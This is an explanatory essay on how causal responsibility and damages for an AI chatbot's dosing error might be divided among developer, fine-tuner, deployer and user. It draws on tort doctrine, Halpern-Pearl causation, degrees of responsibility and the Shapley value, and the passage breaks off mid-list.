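# Dividing causal responsibility for AI harms among developers, fine-tuners, deployers and users

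## The chain from base model to user, and what is being divided

When an AI system contributes to an injury, causal responsibility is the part that each person or company played in the outcome. Dividing it is difficult because the company that sells or runs an AI product often did not make the model inside it. A hospital may buy a chatbot from a software firm, and that firm may rent its model from a large developer and pay another company to adapt it. If the chatbot's bad advice then harms a patient, insurers and lawyers, and a court if the case gets that far, have to work out how much each party contributed to the harm.

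Such a system has four main layers. The base model is a general model a developer trains before anyone adapts it to a particular use. A fine-tune is further training that changes the base model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its responses. The developer may do this itself or leave it to another party, the fine-tuner. The scaffold is the software around the model: the system prompt (standing instructions), the tools the model can call, its memory, its permissions, and any checks on its output. The deployer, the party that puts the system into service, normally chooses the scaffold. The prompt is the last layer, written by the user, who may or may not be the victim.

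| Layer | Who controls it | What that party can change | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Developer | Training data, training method, built-in safeguards, terms of access | How others will adapt the model, and for whom |
| Fine-tune | Fine-tuner | The model's habits, through the examples it trains on | How the developer trained the base model, and which checks the deployer will run |
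| Scaffold | Deployer | Instructions, tools, checks, and whether to offer the system at all | Why the model behaves as it does, and what the fine-tune took away |
| Prompt | User | What to ask, what to mention, whether to act on the answer | Nearly everything above |

Real chains are often longer. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, the law-reform body for England and Wales, lists seven steps, from collecting data to monitoring the finished system. A different company in a different country may carry out each one. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, counts five layers, separating the choice of what the model optimises from the rest of its training and adding a duty to monitor the system after release. The four-layer version is less detailed, but it divides the chain where control most often passes from one party to another.

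Information about a model's risks and uses is harder to pass along the chain than the model itself. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, describe developers who know their models' failure modes but not how the models will be used, and users who know the use but not the failure modes. Deployers, who sit between them, are often smaller and less technically able than the developers, yet they customise the model for the settings where harm occurs. Similarly, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, note that a company that fine-tunes someone else's model may lack the information to spot the risks it has added, while the original developer cannot foresee every modification. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) uses Cobbe and colleagues' term "accountability horizon" for the general condition, in which companies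 see little of the chain beyond the parties they have contracts with.

### "Provider" and "deployer" in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives special meanings to "provider" and "deployer", two common words for these roles, so a reader who moves between the law and the technical literature can easily mistake one party for another. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or commissions one, and then markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is any person or body using an AI system under its own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional.

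Under the Act, an accountancy firm whose staff work with a bought-in chatbot is a deployer, though most people would call it a user. A clinic that commissions a chatbot and offers it under the clinic's name can be a provider, though most people would call the clinic a deployer. A private person asking about a relative's medicine is neither a deployer nor a provider. Reed and colleagues call the Act's usage unhelpful and reserve "deployer" for the businesses between developer and user that adapt a model to a more specific purpose. The everyday sense of "deployer" is more useful for dividing responsibility for a harm, since it identifies the party that chose the scaffold.

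A company's role under the Act can also change. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) gives the main example, in which a downstream company that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July that amended the Act, did not change either definition, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* confirms.

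### A dosing error with four contributors

Consider an invented case. A caregiver asks a clinic's chatbot how much of a medicine to give a relative, and does not mention that the relative has kidney disease. Damaged kidneys clear many drugs slowly, so an ordinary dose can build up to a dangerous level. The chatbot gives an ordinary dose in one confident line. The caregiver follows it, and the patient suffers a loss of $100,000. Something went wrong at every layer:

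- **D**, the developer's contribution: the base model states doses with more confidence than it has grounds for.
- **F**, the fine-tuner's: a third party trained the model to give short answers, and in doing so removed its habit of telling people to check with a pharmacist.
- **S**, the clinic's: the scaffold included a dose-checking tool, and the clinic had switched it off.
- **U**, the caregiver's: the question left out the kidney disease.

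Nobody meant any harm, and each of the four can point to the other three.

The developer's fault is realistic. In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) gave six freely available chatbots three cases of patients with acute kidney injury and asked for antibiotic doses. Average agreement with the published literature was 63%, ranging from 28% for the worst chatbot to 94% for the best. On average, the chatbots acknowledged uncertainty in only 37% of their answers, though one did so in all 18 and another in none. These were the free versions of summer 2025, and the prompts came from clinicians who stated the kidney problem outright, which the caregiver did not. In an older test, *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function*, Barbonus, Sultzer and Bertsche (2026) used the medication lists of 100 geriatric patients and chatbots from October 2024.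 For three of the four chatbots, answer quality fell as kidney function fell and the potential for harm rose. Neither study gives an error rate for the models of late 2026, but together they show that chatbots have made this sort of mistake and that the patients most at risk from overdosing tended to get worse answers.

### The legal vocabulary

A tort is an act or omission, other than a breach of contract, that causes a legally recognised harm for which the injured person can claim money, called damages. The person who sues, here the patient, is the plaintiff. Anyone the plaintiff sues is a defendant, and the patient could in principle sue all four parties.

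The most common tort is negligence, which is roughly carelessness that injures someone to whom the careless party owed a duty. Under American law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), the plaintiff must ordinarily prove a duty, a breach of that duty, an injury, and a causal link between the breach and the injury. Strict product liability does not require carelessness, so a commercial seller of a defective product has to pay even if it took every care, although the plaintiff must still show that the defect caused the injury.

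### Four questions about one harm

Everyday talk about responsibility mixes up four questions: whether an act was a cause of the harm at all, how much it contributed, how much the party was at fault, and what the party must pay. Saying that the clinic was "40% responsible" could answer any of the last three, and the right figure may differ for each.

The clinic's decision to switch off a safety check looks careless, and perhaps was. But if the tool only compared each dose with the normal adult maximum and had no data on the patient's kidneys, the chatbot's answer would have passed the check and the patient would have taken the same dose. In that case the clinic was at fault, but its decision was not a cause of the harm, so a negligence claim based on that decision would fail.

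The caregiver may be in the opposite position. If the caregiver had mentioned kidney disease, the chatbot might well have suggested a lower dose, in which case the omission was a cause, and possibly a large one. But many people do not know that kidney function affects dosing, and the chatbot did not ask about it. A court could reasonably decide that the caregiver did what an ordinary person would do and was not at fault.

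When two parties both carelessly contributed to a harm, the one that contributed more may be less at fault, because contribution depends on what would have happened otherwise, while fault depends on what a party knew or should have known and what it did about it. If most caregivers who see the advice to ask a pharmacist do ask one, the fine-tuner made a great difference to the patient's chances by removing that advice. But the fine-tuner only wanted shorter answers, and Williams and colleagues stress that downstream modifications can raise risk without anyone intending it. If reasonable testing would have been unlikely to reveal the loss of the advice, the fine-tuner's fault is slight. The developer's fault is serious if it knew from its own tests that the model overstated its confidence about doses and released it without a warning, even if a more hesitant answer would have changed few caregivers'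 minds.

Payment follows its own rules, some of which have little to do with either. Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* summarises a July 2026 legal statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body that sets out how English law applies to new technology. According to the statement, contracts will generally settle who bears a loss among companies in a supply chain, and the parties are free to shift it as they like. A contract could therefore leave the clinic paying for the fine-tuner's mistake. The statement also covers duties that a party cannot hand to someone else. A National Health Service hospital trust owes such a duty to its patients, and cannot escape liability by blaming a defect on the company that developed its AI tool. It might have to compensate the patient first and pursue the developer afterwards, if the developer can still pay.

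Liability also depends on the country. According to Whittaker, strict liability in English law probably does not cover purely software AI systems. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability to the makers of defective software. A developer that took reasonable care could therefore owe the patient compensation in an EU country but not in England, for the same injury from the same model.

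Hilbert asks only three questions about each party: whether the conduct and its intention belong to that party (attribution), whether the party's choices caused a foreseeable harm (causation), and what its proportional share is (apportionment). The share follows from the first two answers. This suits a court that has to assign each party one percentage. But a single figure doesn't distinguish the caregiver, who may have contributed a lot with little fault, from a developer who contributed little with a lot of fault.

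### Why chains are hard to divide

The effect of each of the four contributions depends on the others, so they cannot simply be added together. The model's overconfidence is less dangerous when every answer ends with advice to see a pharmacist. A missing dose check does no damage when the dose is right, and the dose might have been right if the caregiver had mentioned the kidneys. Reed and colleagues describe risks of this kind, which come from the way several companies' technologies combine and may not appear until somebody uses the finished system.

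*Law at the Speed of AI* argues that liability for a failure in a layer can go to whoever controls that layer, and that naming a downstream company as the system's owner should not make it answerable for layers it cannot control. The second claim seems right. The first works when the failure is within one layer, as it would be if the clinic's tool had contained the wrong maximum dose. In the dosing case, however, each layer might have been tolerable if the others had been better. Knowing who controls each layer then establishes who could have prevented the harm, which may be all four parties, but it doesn't determine each party's share of responsibility.

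The evidence is also scattered. The developer holds the training records and test results, the fine-tuner has the examples it used, the clinic has its settings and perhaps a log of the conversation, and the caregiver remembers what happened next. The patient has to prove the case but starts with almost none of this evidence, and commercial confidentiality keeps much of it from being disclosed. Hopkins and Klyman (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, observe that AI supply chains lack the modularity and ordinary supply-chain practices that let other industries identify and isolate failures. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, warned that firms dealing directly with customers may lack the power or access to fix the problems they find. The patient can't rely on asking the chatbot either, because a language model will produce a plausible account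 of its reasoning on request, but that account may not be true, as Reed and colleagues note.

The AI system itself cannot take a share. The Law Commission explains that it has no legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute it. When a nurse negligently gives a wrong dose, the law can make the employer pay for the nurse's negligence. This requires a wrongdoer who is a legal person, and Whittaker reports that English law will not treat an AI system as one. The whole $100,000 loss must therefore fall on the people and companies around the chatbot or stay with the patient.

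Opinions differ on how often the patient will be left to bear the loss. Reed and colleagues think that autonomous AI weakens the foresight and control on which responsibility normally rests, perhaps enough to break the causal link to any particular human. Hilbert argues, in effect, that the link never breaks, because somebody chose the objective, the data, the safeguards and the prompt. The Law Commission is more cautious than either. It says that gaps in liability are possible but not inevitable, and that the law already leaves some harms without anyone to pay for them.

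Hilbert's view looks stronger for the dosing error, since all four contributions trace back to something an identifiable person or company did or failed to do. But an unbroken chain only shows who might be responsible, and Hilbert himself considers how to divide responsibility among them unresolved. The first gap he identifies in present law is a case in which one company supplies the data, a second trains the base model, a third fine-tunes it, a fourth deploys it and a user causes harm. Each party's proportional contribution is difficult to prove in such a case.

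## When a contribution counts as a cause

The usual legal test of causation is the but-for test, under which an act caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, the American Law Institute's influential summary of American injury law, makes this the general standard for what it calls factual cause. Liability also requires that the harm was among the foreseeable risks of the conduct. As part of this separate requirement, courts consider whether a later party's act supersedes an earlier one.

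The but-for test does not count carelessness as a cause if the harm would have happened anyway. In *Doull v. Foster* (2021), a jury found that a nurse practitioner had negligently failed to diagnose blood clots in a patient's lungs but had not caused the patient's later death. A defence expert had testified that the disease was already so advanced that an earlier diagnosis would not have changed the outcome. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court upheld the verdict.

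To apply the test to the dosing error, suppose that either a hesitant answer or the advice the fine-tune removed would have sent the caregiver to a pharmacist. Suppose also that the clinic's tool could read the patient's kidney results and would have blocked the dose, and that the chatbot would have suggested a lower dose if the caregiver had mentioned the kidney disease. Correcting any one of the four mistakes would then have spared the patient, so D, F, S and U are each a but-for cause of the whole $100,000 loss, not just a quarter of it.

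The court in *Doull* held that a harm can have any number of but-for causes. It rejected the argument by the patient's family that a harm with several possible causes needs a looser test because no single one could be "the" but-for cause. The U.S. Supreme Court illustrated the point with baseball in *Burrage v. United States* (2014). If a team wins 1–0, the victory resulted from its one home run, and also from good pitching and the coach's choice of batter. If the team wins 5–2, the same home run is no longer a but-for cause.

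When safeguards back each other up, a harm tends to have several but-for causes. If any one of three checks would have prevented the harm had it worked, the harm required all three to fail, so each failure was necessary. The developer therefore cannot deny causation by pointing out that the clinic's tool should have caught the error.

### Two cases that break the test

Suppose instead that a fine-tuner has trained the model to give everyone the maximum dose, regardless of kidney function. A user caring for a relative falsely claims to be a specialist running an approved trial. The original model would have given the same dangerous dose in response to that claim, and the fine-tuned model would have given it without the claim. Neither the fine-tuning nor the prompt is a but-for cause of the harm, so both parties escape liability under that test, although either would have been liable if the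 other had behaved well. Lawyers call such a harm overdetermined. Their standard example is two fires that merge and destroy a house when either would have destroyed it alone.

The test also fails when one fault causes harm before a second fault can cause the same harm, which philosophers call preemption. Suppose the chatbot tells the caregiver at noon to give the patient a dangerous dose, and the caregiver does so at once. A reminder system from a different vendor was due to text the same wrong dose at one o'clock, and the caregiver would have followed that. The chatbot's answer clearly caused the harm, but it fails the but-for test because the patient would have been hurt without it.

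Describing the harm more exactly, as an overdose at noon, would make the chatbot a cause, since that overdose would not have happened without it. But it would also make anyone who changes the timing of a harm a cause of that harm. A nurse who keeps a dying patient alive for another hour would count as a cause of the death, since the patient would not otherwise have died at that moment.

### The legal repairs

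The first two Restatements dealt with overdetermined harm by treating a negligent act as a cause if it was a "substantial factor" in bringing the harm about. But they also used the phrase for ordinary negligence cases, where they still required but-for causation. The Petrie-Flom Center (2022) notes that courts add to the confusion by using it in toxic-exposure cases, where the problem is instead that nobody can tell which of many exposures was necessary.

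The Massachusetts court concluded that the phrase could be too strict, because "substantial" suggests that a necessary cause must also be a large one, and too lenient, because jurors may not ask whether the act made any difference. The second risk applies to AI cases, where a jury might well call the clinic's decision to switch off a safety check "substantial" even if the check could not have caught the error. The court dropped the test but left open whether to keep it in toxic-exposure cases. Two of the five justices would have kept the test for harms with multiple causes, arguing that the change would hurt plaintiffs with legitimate claims and that the confusion it was meant to cure did not exist.

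The Restatement (Third) replaced the phrase with a narrower rule, § 27. If several acts occur, and each alone would have been a but-for cause of the harm at the same time, each counts as a factual cause. Under this rule, the fine-tuner and the manipulative user are both causes. According to Sebok (2024), the rule applies even if one cause is innocent, so the fine-tuner would still be a cause if the user had honestly believed the false claim. Courts expect to need the rule rarely, and *Premises Liability* (2024), a Massachusetts jury instruction, keeps it as a supplement for "the rare case". As worded, § 27 does not cover the text message, because the message alone would have caused the harm an hour later.

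The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a more general fix in *Causation in Tort Law* (1985), the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Under this test, as quoted in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020), a cause is a condition "necessary for the sufficiency of a set of existing antecedent conditions" that was enough to produce the result. The fine-tune, a question about the dose and a caregiver who follows the answer make up one such set. Without the fine-tune, the rest of that set is not enough, so the fine-tune is a cause. The manipulative prompt is a cause for the same reason, in a set that leaves out the fine-tune.

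Wright's later version handles preemption by tracing causation through a chain of such links. The chatbot's answer led the caregiver to give the dose at noon, and that dose injured the patient. A similar chain from the text message would require the caregiver to have read the message and acted on it. That never happened, and a set can include only conditions that existed, so no such chain connects the message to the injury.

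Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, regard the but-for test as a special case of NESS that works only when the outcome is not overdetermined. They also distinguish causation from a limit on liability that courts often confuse with it. Under this limit, a defendant may owe nothing if an event for which nobody is responsible would almost certainly have caused the same injury anyway. If the patient's illness had been about to do the same damage, the chatbot's answer would still be a cause, but the patient might receive no compensation.

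Wright (2021), in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, reports that academics generally accept the NESS test and that courts that know of it increasingly do too. Edelman, an Australian judge, disagrees in his 2015 lecture *Understanding Causation and Attribution of Responsibility*, where he holds that an event is a cause only if the outcome would not have happened without it. On that view, a court would need a reason other than causation to hold both the fine-tuner and the user liable. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, objects that the NESS test leaves "sufficient" undefined.

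### The Halpern-Pearl definition

Halpern and Judea Pearl, another computer scientist, avoid that gap by starting from an explicit model. Its variables record what happened, and its equations give each variable's value from the others. They can then change a variable and work through the equations to find what would have happened instead.

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives the simplest version. An act is a cause of a harm if three conditions hold:

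- The act and the harm both occurred.
- The harm would not have occurred if the act had been different and some set of other variables (possibly none) had kept the values they actually had.
- The cause contains nothing superfluous, so that dropping a lit match can cause a fire, but dropping a match and sneezing cannot.

The chatbot and the text message fit into a model with five yes-or-no variables, built like Halpern's own example of two children throwing rocks at a bottle. Let A be the chatbot's dangerous answer and T the faulty reminder system. Let G be the caregiver giving the overdose on the chatbot's advice, M the caregiver giving it because of the message, and H the harm. The equations are:

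- G = A
- M = T and not G
- H = G or M

In the actual case A, T, G and H are true, and M is false. If A alone becomes false, M becomes true and the patient is still hurt, so the but-for test fails. But the definition allows M to stay false, its actual value, and then removing the chatbot's answer removes the harm, so the answer is a cause. The faulty reminder system is not a cause, because the caregiver has already given the overdose and removing T makes no difference, whichever variables keep their actual values.

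The two definitions treat the overdetermined case differently. The original 2001 definition allowed other variables to take values they did not actually have, so one could suppose the prompt was absent, and the fine-tune would count as a cause. The 2015 version forbids this, so the fine-tune and the prompt together are the cause, and each alone is only "part of a cause". Halpern considers it an advantage that the newer version distinguishes this case from one in which both faults were needed. For a court, the difference may be mostly verbal, since Halpern also notes that parts of causes often match what people ordinarily call causes.

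Contributions of unequal size are harder to classify. In another of Halpern's examples, company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill them, both companies are but-for causes. If it takes 50, each is part of a cause. If it takes 80, only A is a cause under the 2015 definition, although Halpern notes that the law would typically count B as well. A fine-tuner that adds bad dosing examples to a model that already had enough of them to give dangerous answers is like company B in the 80-kilogram case.

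### Degrees of responsibility

All these tests give a yes or a no, or at most "part of". Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, extend the original definition to give each cause a degree of responsibility:

degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the act decisive. An act that is not a cause has a degree of 0.

Their main example is an election with 11 voters. If the winner takes it 6–5, any one of the six supporters could have reversed the result by switching sides. No other change is needed, so k is 0 and each of the six has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the vote is 11–0, five other people must switch before any one person's vote becomes decisive, so k is 5 and each voter's degree is 1/6. Chockler reports in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) that the measure matches, at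 least qualitatively, how people assign responsibility.

These degrees are not shares, because they need not add up to one. They add up to 6 in the close election and to 11/6 in the unanimous one. In the dosing error, D, F, S and U each have a degree of 1, so a court that multiplied each degree by the loss would award the patient $400,000, four times the loss. The fine-tune and the manipulative prompt each have a degree of 1/2, so their degrees happen to add up to one.

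Rescaling the degrees to sum to one would not make them sensible shares either. Suppose that preventing a harm would have required a change by the clinic and a change by either the developer or the fine-tuner. Each of the three has a degree of 1/2, because one other change makes its conduct decisive, so rescaling would give each a share of one third. Yet the clinic's change was necessary, while the developer's and the fine-tuner's were interchangeable. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) makes this criticism with an example of the same structure. Its alternative, based on the Shapley value, compares the parties within one case, whereas degrees of responsibility are meant for comparing different cases.

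### Blame depends on what a party knew

Chockler and Halpern define degree of blame separately, as the degree of responsibility a party should have expected its act to have. They average this over the situations the party thought possible beforehand, weighted by their probability. In their firing-squad example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one rifle holds a live bullet and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

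In the dosing case, suppose the fine-tuner believed there was a 2% chance that removing the pharmacist advice would be decisive in an injury, and a 98% chance that it would not contribute at all. Its degree of blame is 0.02, even though its degree of responsibility turned out to be 1. If ordinary testing would have shown a 30% chance, its degree of blame is 0.30 relative to what it should have known. Chockler and Halpern make the same distinction for a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for patients with high blood pressure. The doctor's blame is zero given what the doctor knew, but high if the danger was well documented and the doctor should have checked.

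This is closer to legal fault than the degree of responsibility is, but by design it leaves out what a party intended and what else it could have done. A fine-tuner that could have kept the pharmacist advice without giving anything up gets the same score as one that could not have kept it at all.

### When the same prompt harms only sometimes

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a safe dose in one run and a dangerous dose in the next. The Halpern-Pearl equations are deterministic, but a modeller can treat the random draws as background conditions and assign them probabilities, as Chockler and Halpern suggest for uncertainty generally. Each set of draws then determines whether the fine-tune made the difference. After an accident, however, often nobody knows what the draws were.

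Error rates can set a minimum for the probability that a fine-tune caused a harmful answer. Suppose the chatbot gives a dangerous dose in 30 of 100 runs with the fine-tune and in 10 of 100 without it. If both sets of runs use the same random draws, at most 10 of the 30 dangerous answers would have occurred anyway. The fine-tune was therefore a but-for cause of at least 20 of them, so the chance that it caused any particular one is at least two-thirds. If the rates were 15 and 10, the minimum would be only one-third, and we could not tell from the rates alone whether causation was more likely than not.

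American courts use similar reasoning in cases about toxic substances. According to a draft of the Restatement (Third), courts have generally let a jury decide whether a substance caused a plaintiff's disease when exposure more than doubles the rate of the disease. The American Law Institute also warns that no scientific method can establish the cause of one person's disease from group studies.

Raising the probability of harm is not enough by itself to make a contribution a cause. In *Burrage*, a man died after taking heroin and several other drugs. A medical examiner testified that death would have been "very less likely" without the heroin, but no expert could say that he would have lived. The Supreme Court held that the dealer could not receive the longer sentence for a sale resulting in death without proof of but-for causation, at least where the heroin would not have been enough to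 kill on its own. Because *Burrage* was a criminal case, causation had to be proved beyond reasonable doubt, whereas the patient in the dosing case would need to show only that it was more likely than not.

A change that makes a system safer overall can still cause a particular injury. A fine-tune might cut dangerous answers from 30 in 100 to 10 in 100, but the original model might have answered safely in some of those 10 cases. The lower rate would be a good argument that the fine-tuner took reasonable care, but it would not disprove that the fine-tune caused a particular injury.

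### The choice of model

The main objection to the Halpern-Pearl approach is that its answers depend on which variables the modeller includes. If the model of the chatbot and the text message leaves out G and M, the two faults look identical and the faulty reminder system becomes a cause, or part of one. The choice of variables also affects degrees of responsibility. In the rock-throwing version, the child whose rock hits first has a degree of 1/2 in the simple model and 1 in the fuller one. It falls back to 1/2 if the modeller rules out the odd possibility that the other child throws, unobstructed, and misses.

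In the overdetermined case, the user's lawyer could exploit this by adding a single variable for "the prompt worked on a model without the fine-tune", which is false because the fine-tune was present. Under the 2015 definition, the fine-tune then becomes the only cause, and the prompt is not part of any cause. The fine-tuner's lawyer could add the corresponding variable for the fine-tune and get the opposite result from the same facts.

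Halpern analyses a forest fire with the same structure and calls this sensitivity a feature, because a modeller who adds such a variable has shown an interest in that mechanism and the answer reflects that interest. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008), he had already conceded that equations alone do not settle causation, and added information about what normally happens. He says in the 2015 paper that he knows of no convincing way to prove that a definition is the right one and can only show that it is useful.

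The reply works well when the disputed variable represents a fact that evidence can settle. For example, message logs could show whether the caregiver acted on the chatbot's answer or on the text message. The reply works less well for the fine-tune and the manipulative prompt. Both were fully present when the AI model produced its answer, and either would have been enough to produce it, so a causal model that makes one of them the sole cause assumes what the lawyer wanted to prove.

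## How large a contribution is

Once a court has found that D, F, S and U all caused the overdose, it may ask which of them contributed most. Philosophers disagree about whether that question has an answer.

### Whether causation comes in degrees

Sartorio (2020), in *More of a Cause?*, argues that it has none. Her subject is war, where some philosophers hold that civilians are not liable to attack because they contribute so little to an unjust war. Her argument, as she summarises it in *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees*, has three steps:

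1. If causes contributed to different degrees, there would be several equally plausible ways to measure their contributions.
2. These measures sometimes rank the same causes differently, and no principle settles which ranking is right, which is unacceptable.
3. Therefore, causal contributions do not come in degrees.

Sartorio considers two measures of a cause's contribution, which are how close it comes to being sufficient for the effect and how close it comes to being necessary. In her example of a dish of black beans and cilantro, the beans make up much of the dish, but pinto beans would have done just as well. There is less cilantro, but no other herb would give the same taste. The beans contribute more by the first measure and the cilantro by the second, and she concludes that it makes no sense to ask which contributed more overall.

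Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg (2026), in *Degrees of Token Causality*, accept that the measures conflict but deny that this matters. One might add that height and weight also rank people differently, though both come in degrees. Illari and colleagues point to experiments in which people were fully confident that something was a weak cause, so a low rating need not express doubt. But they agree with Sartorio that degrees of causation cannot set degrees of moral responsibility. A court dividing damages also cannot use several measures for several purposes, as a scientist can, because it needs one figure for each party.

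Kaiserman (2016), in *Causal Contribution*, takes a middle position, and develops it in his thesis, *Cause and Context* (2016). He agrees that causation itself is all-or-nothing, but argues that contributions to it are not:

1. Several events can cause an effect together although none causes it alone, just as Alice and Bob can surround a tree by joining hands.
2. Surrounding a tree is all-or-nothing, yet Alice contributes more to it if she has longer arms.
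3. Causing an effect has the same structure, so one event can contribute more to it than another.

Kaiserman measures a cause's contribution by dividing the probability of the effect given that cause by the sum of these probabilities for all the causes. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.2, the contributions are about 0.82 and 0.18, as his *Partial Liability—Corrigendum* (2017) confirms. The method also works where no single act made a difference. In one example, a committee votes unanimously to keep old equipment, which later injures an employee. The chair has two votes and the other three members have one each. Any one of the four could have voted the other way without changing the result. But the chair and one colleague together had enough votes to pass the motion, and Kaiserman's formula gives the chair 0.58 of their joint contribution and the colleague 0.42.

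Kaiserman's formula shows that a measure is possible, but it does not answer Sartorio. It measures how close each cause came to being sufficient, and someone who cares about necessity has no reason to accept that measure. The shares also shrink as the list of causes grows. A drunk driver might have contributed 0.6 to a crash if the only other listed cause is rain, and much less if the list includes the tyres and the slope of the road, so every defendant in a lawsuit would have a reason to add causes to the list.

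### Sixteen versions of the dosing error

In the dosing case so far, correcting any one of the four mistakes would certainly have protected the patient, but real safeguards work only some of the time. Suppose testers could repeat the caregiver's conversation many times, with every combination of mistakes and corrections, and record how often the patient was harmed.

The corrected base model is suitably cautious about doses. The corrected fine-tune still gives short answers but keeps the advice to ask a pharmacist. The corrected scaffold has the dose check switched on, and the corrected prompt mentions the kidney disease. Let v be the probability of harm when the listed faults are present and careful versions replace the rest. These figures are invented:

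| Faults present | v |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| D | 0.04 |
| F | 0.04 |
| S | 0 |
| U | 0 |
| D, F | 0.08 |
| D, S | 0.04 |
| D, U | 0.04 |
| F, S | 0.16 |
| F, U | 0.24 |
| S, U | 0 |
| D, F, S | 0.20 |
| D, F, U | 0.28 |
| D, S, U | 0.04 |
| F, S, U | 0.36 |
| D, F, S, U | 0.80 |

The pharmacist advice provides most of the protection, keeping the risk at or below 0.04 whichever other faults are present. The faults also amplify one another, since all four together produce more than twice the risk of any three.

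A fault's marginal contribution is the amount it adds to the risk when it joins a given set of other faults. It depends heavily on which faults are already there:

| Fault | Fall in risk if only this fault is corrected | Rise in risk if only this fault is present |
|---|---|---|
| D | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| F | 0.76 | 0.04 |
| S | 0.52 | 0 |
| U | 0.60 | 0 |
| Total | 2.32 | 0.08 |

A court could not use either column directly to divide the loss. The total risk is 0.80, so for a $100,000 injury the court would collect $290,000 if it charged each party for the fall in risk and $10,000 if it charged each party for the rise.

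Sartorio's conflict appears here too. The fall in risk measures how close a fault came to being necessary, and by that measure the caregiver contributed more than the developer. The rise in risk measures how close a fault came to being sufficient, and by that measure the order is reversed.

Kaiserman's formula needs a further piece of information, which is how common the other faults are. If they are all rare, the developer and the fine-tuner each get about half and the other two get almost nothing. If each of the other faults occurs half the time, independently, the shares are about 21.6% for D, 30.7% for F, 22.7% for S and 25% for U. (Strictly, the formula applies only to causes that together guarantee the harm, so this is a loose application.)

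### Averaging over every order

The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, uses all 16 rows. The four faults can be added one at a time, starting from none, in 24 different orders. A fault's Shapley value is the amount it raises the risk when added, averaged over all 24 orders.

The clinic's fault adds nothing if it arrives before the fine-tuner's, which happens in 12 of the 24 orders. In six orders it arrives after the fine-tuner's but not last, and adds 0.12. In the remaining six it arrives last and adds 0.52. The average is:

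(12 × 0 + 6 × 0.12 + 6 × 0.52) / 24 = 0.16

The general formula, for a fault i among n faults, is:

Shapley value of i = the sum, over every set X that leaves out i, of [x! (n − x − 1)! / n!] × [v(X with i) − v(X)]

Here x is the number of faults in X, and the fraction in the first bracket is the proportion of orders in which the faults in X, and no others, come before i. With four faults in total, this proportion is 1/4 when X contains none or all three of the other faults, and 1/12 when X contains one or two of them.

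The four values are 0.14 for D, 0.30 for F, 0.16 for S and 0.20 for U. They add up to 0.80, so dividing each by 0.80 gives shares of 17.5%, 37.5%, 20% and 25%. Of the $100,000, the developer would pay $17,500, the fine-tuner $37,500 and the clinic $20,000, and the caregiver's part would be $25,000. The one-in-five chance that the patient would have escaped harm does not reduce these amounts, because the harm did happen.

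Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, recommend the method for dividing damages. They rest the case partly on a proof by the economist Peyton Young that it is the only rule with three properties, or axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the values add up to the total, so the victim recovers the whole loss and no more.
- **Symmetry:** two faults that add the same amount to every combination receive the same value.
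- **Monotonicity:** if the facts change and none of a fault's marginal contributions falls, its value does not fall.

These axioms give a court a reason to combine necessity and sufficiency in this particular way, and Sartorio thought no such reason could be found. They do not refute her, since anyone who rejects an axiom can reject the result. But a court needs a rule that it can state in advance and apply consistently, even if that rule does not reveal a true degree of causation. The Shapley value meets that need better than either column of marginal contributions.

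### The choice of baseline

The caregiver's 25% share depends on comparing the actual question with a careful one. If we compare it with no question at all, every combination without U has a risk of 0, because a chatbot that nobody consults cannot give a dangerous dose. The other eight rows stay the same, but the shares become 15% for the developer, 32.5% for the fine-tuner, 17.5% for the clinic and 35% for the caregiver.

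The caregiver's share of the loss has risen by $10,000 although nobody behaved differently. If the baseline is a careful question, the developer's overconfidence creates a risk of 0.04 by itself, so the developer bears all of it. If the baseline is no question, that risk arises only if the caregiver also asks one, so the caregiver bears half of it.

Both baselines accurately describe what would have happened, so testing cannot show which is right. The choice depends on what the caregiver owed the patient. It is reasonable to expect a caregiver to mention a known illness, but it would be odd to say the caregiver had a duty not to consult a chatbot the clinic provided for the purpose. The careful question is therefore the better baseline here. If the clinic had told caregivers never to use the chatbot for dosing, the case for the other baseline would be much stronger.

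The same choice arises for every party. We could compare the developer's conduct with releasing no model, the clinic's with offering no chatbot, and the caregiver's, as before, with asking no question. If the fine-tuner's baseline is still a careful fine-tune, its share falls from 37.5%, the largest of the four, to 23.75%, the smallest, and the other three bear about 25.4% each. A lawyer may therefore gain more by choosing the baselines than by disputing the test results.

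### Why divide joint effects equally?

The Shapley value also contains a less visible judgment. The total risk of 0.80 breaks down into five parts:

- 0.04 comes from the developer's fault alone.
- 0.04 comes from the fine-tuner's fault alone.
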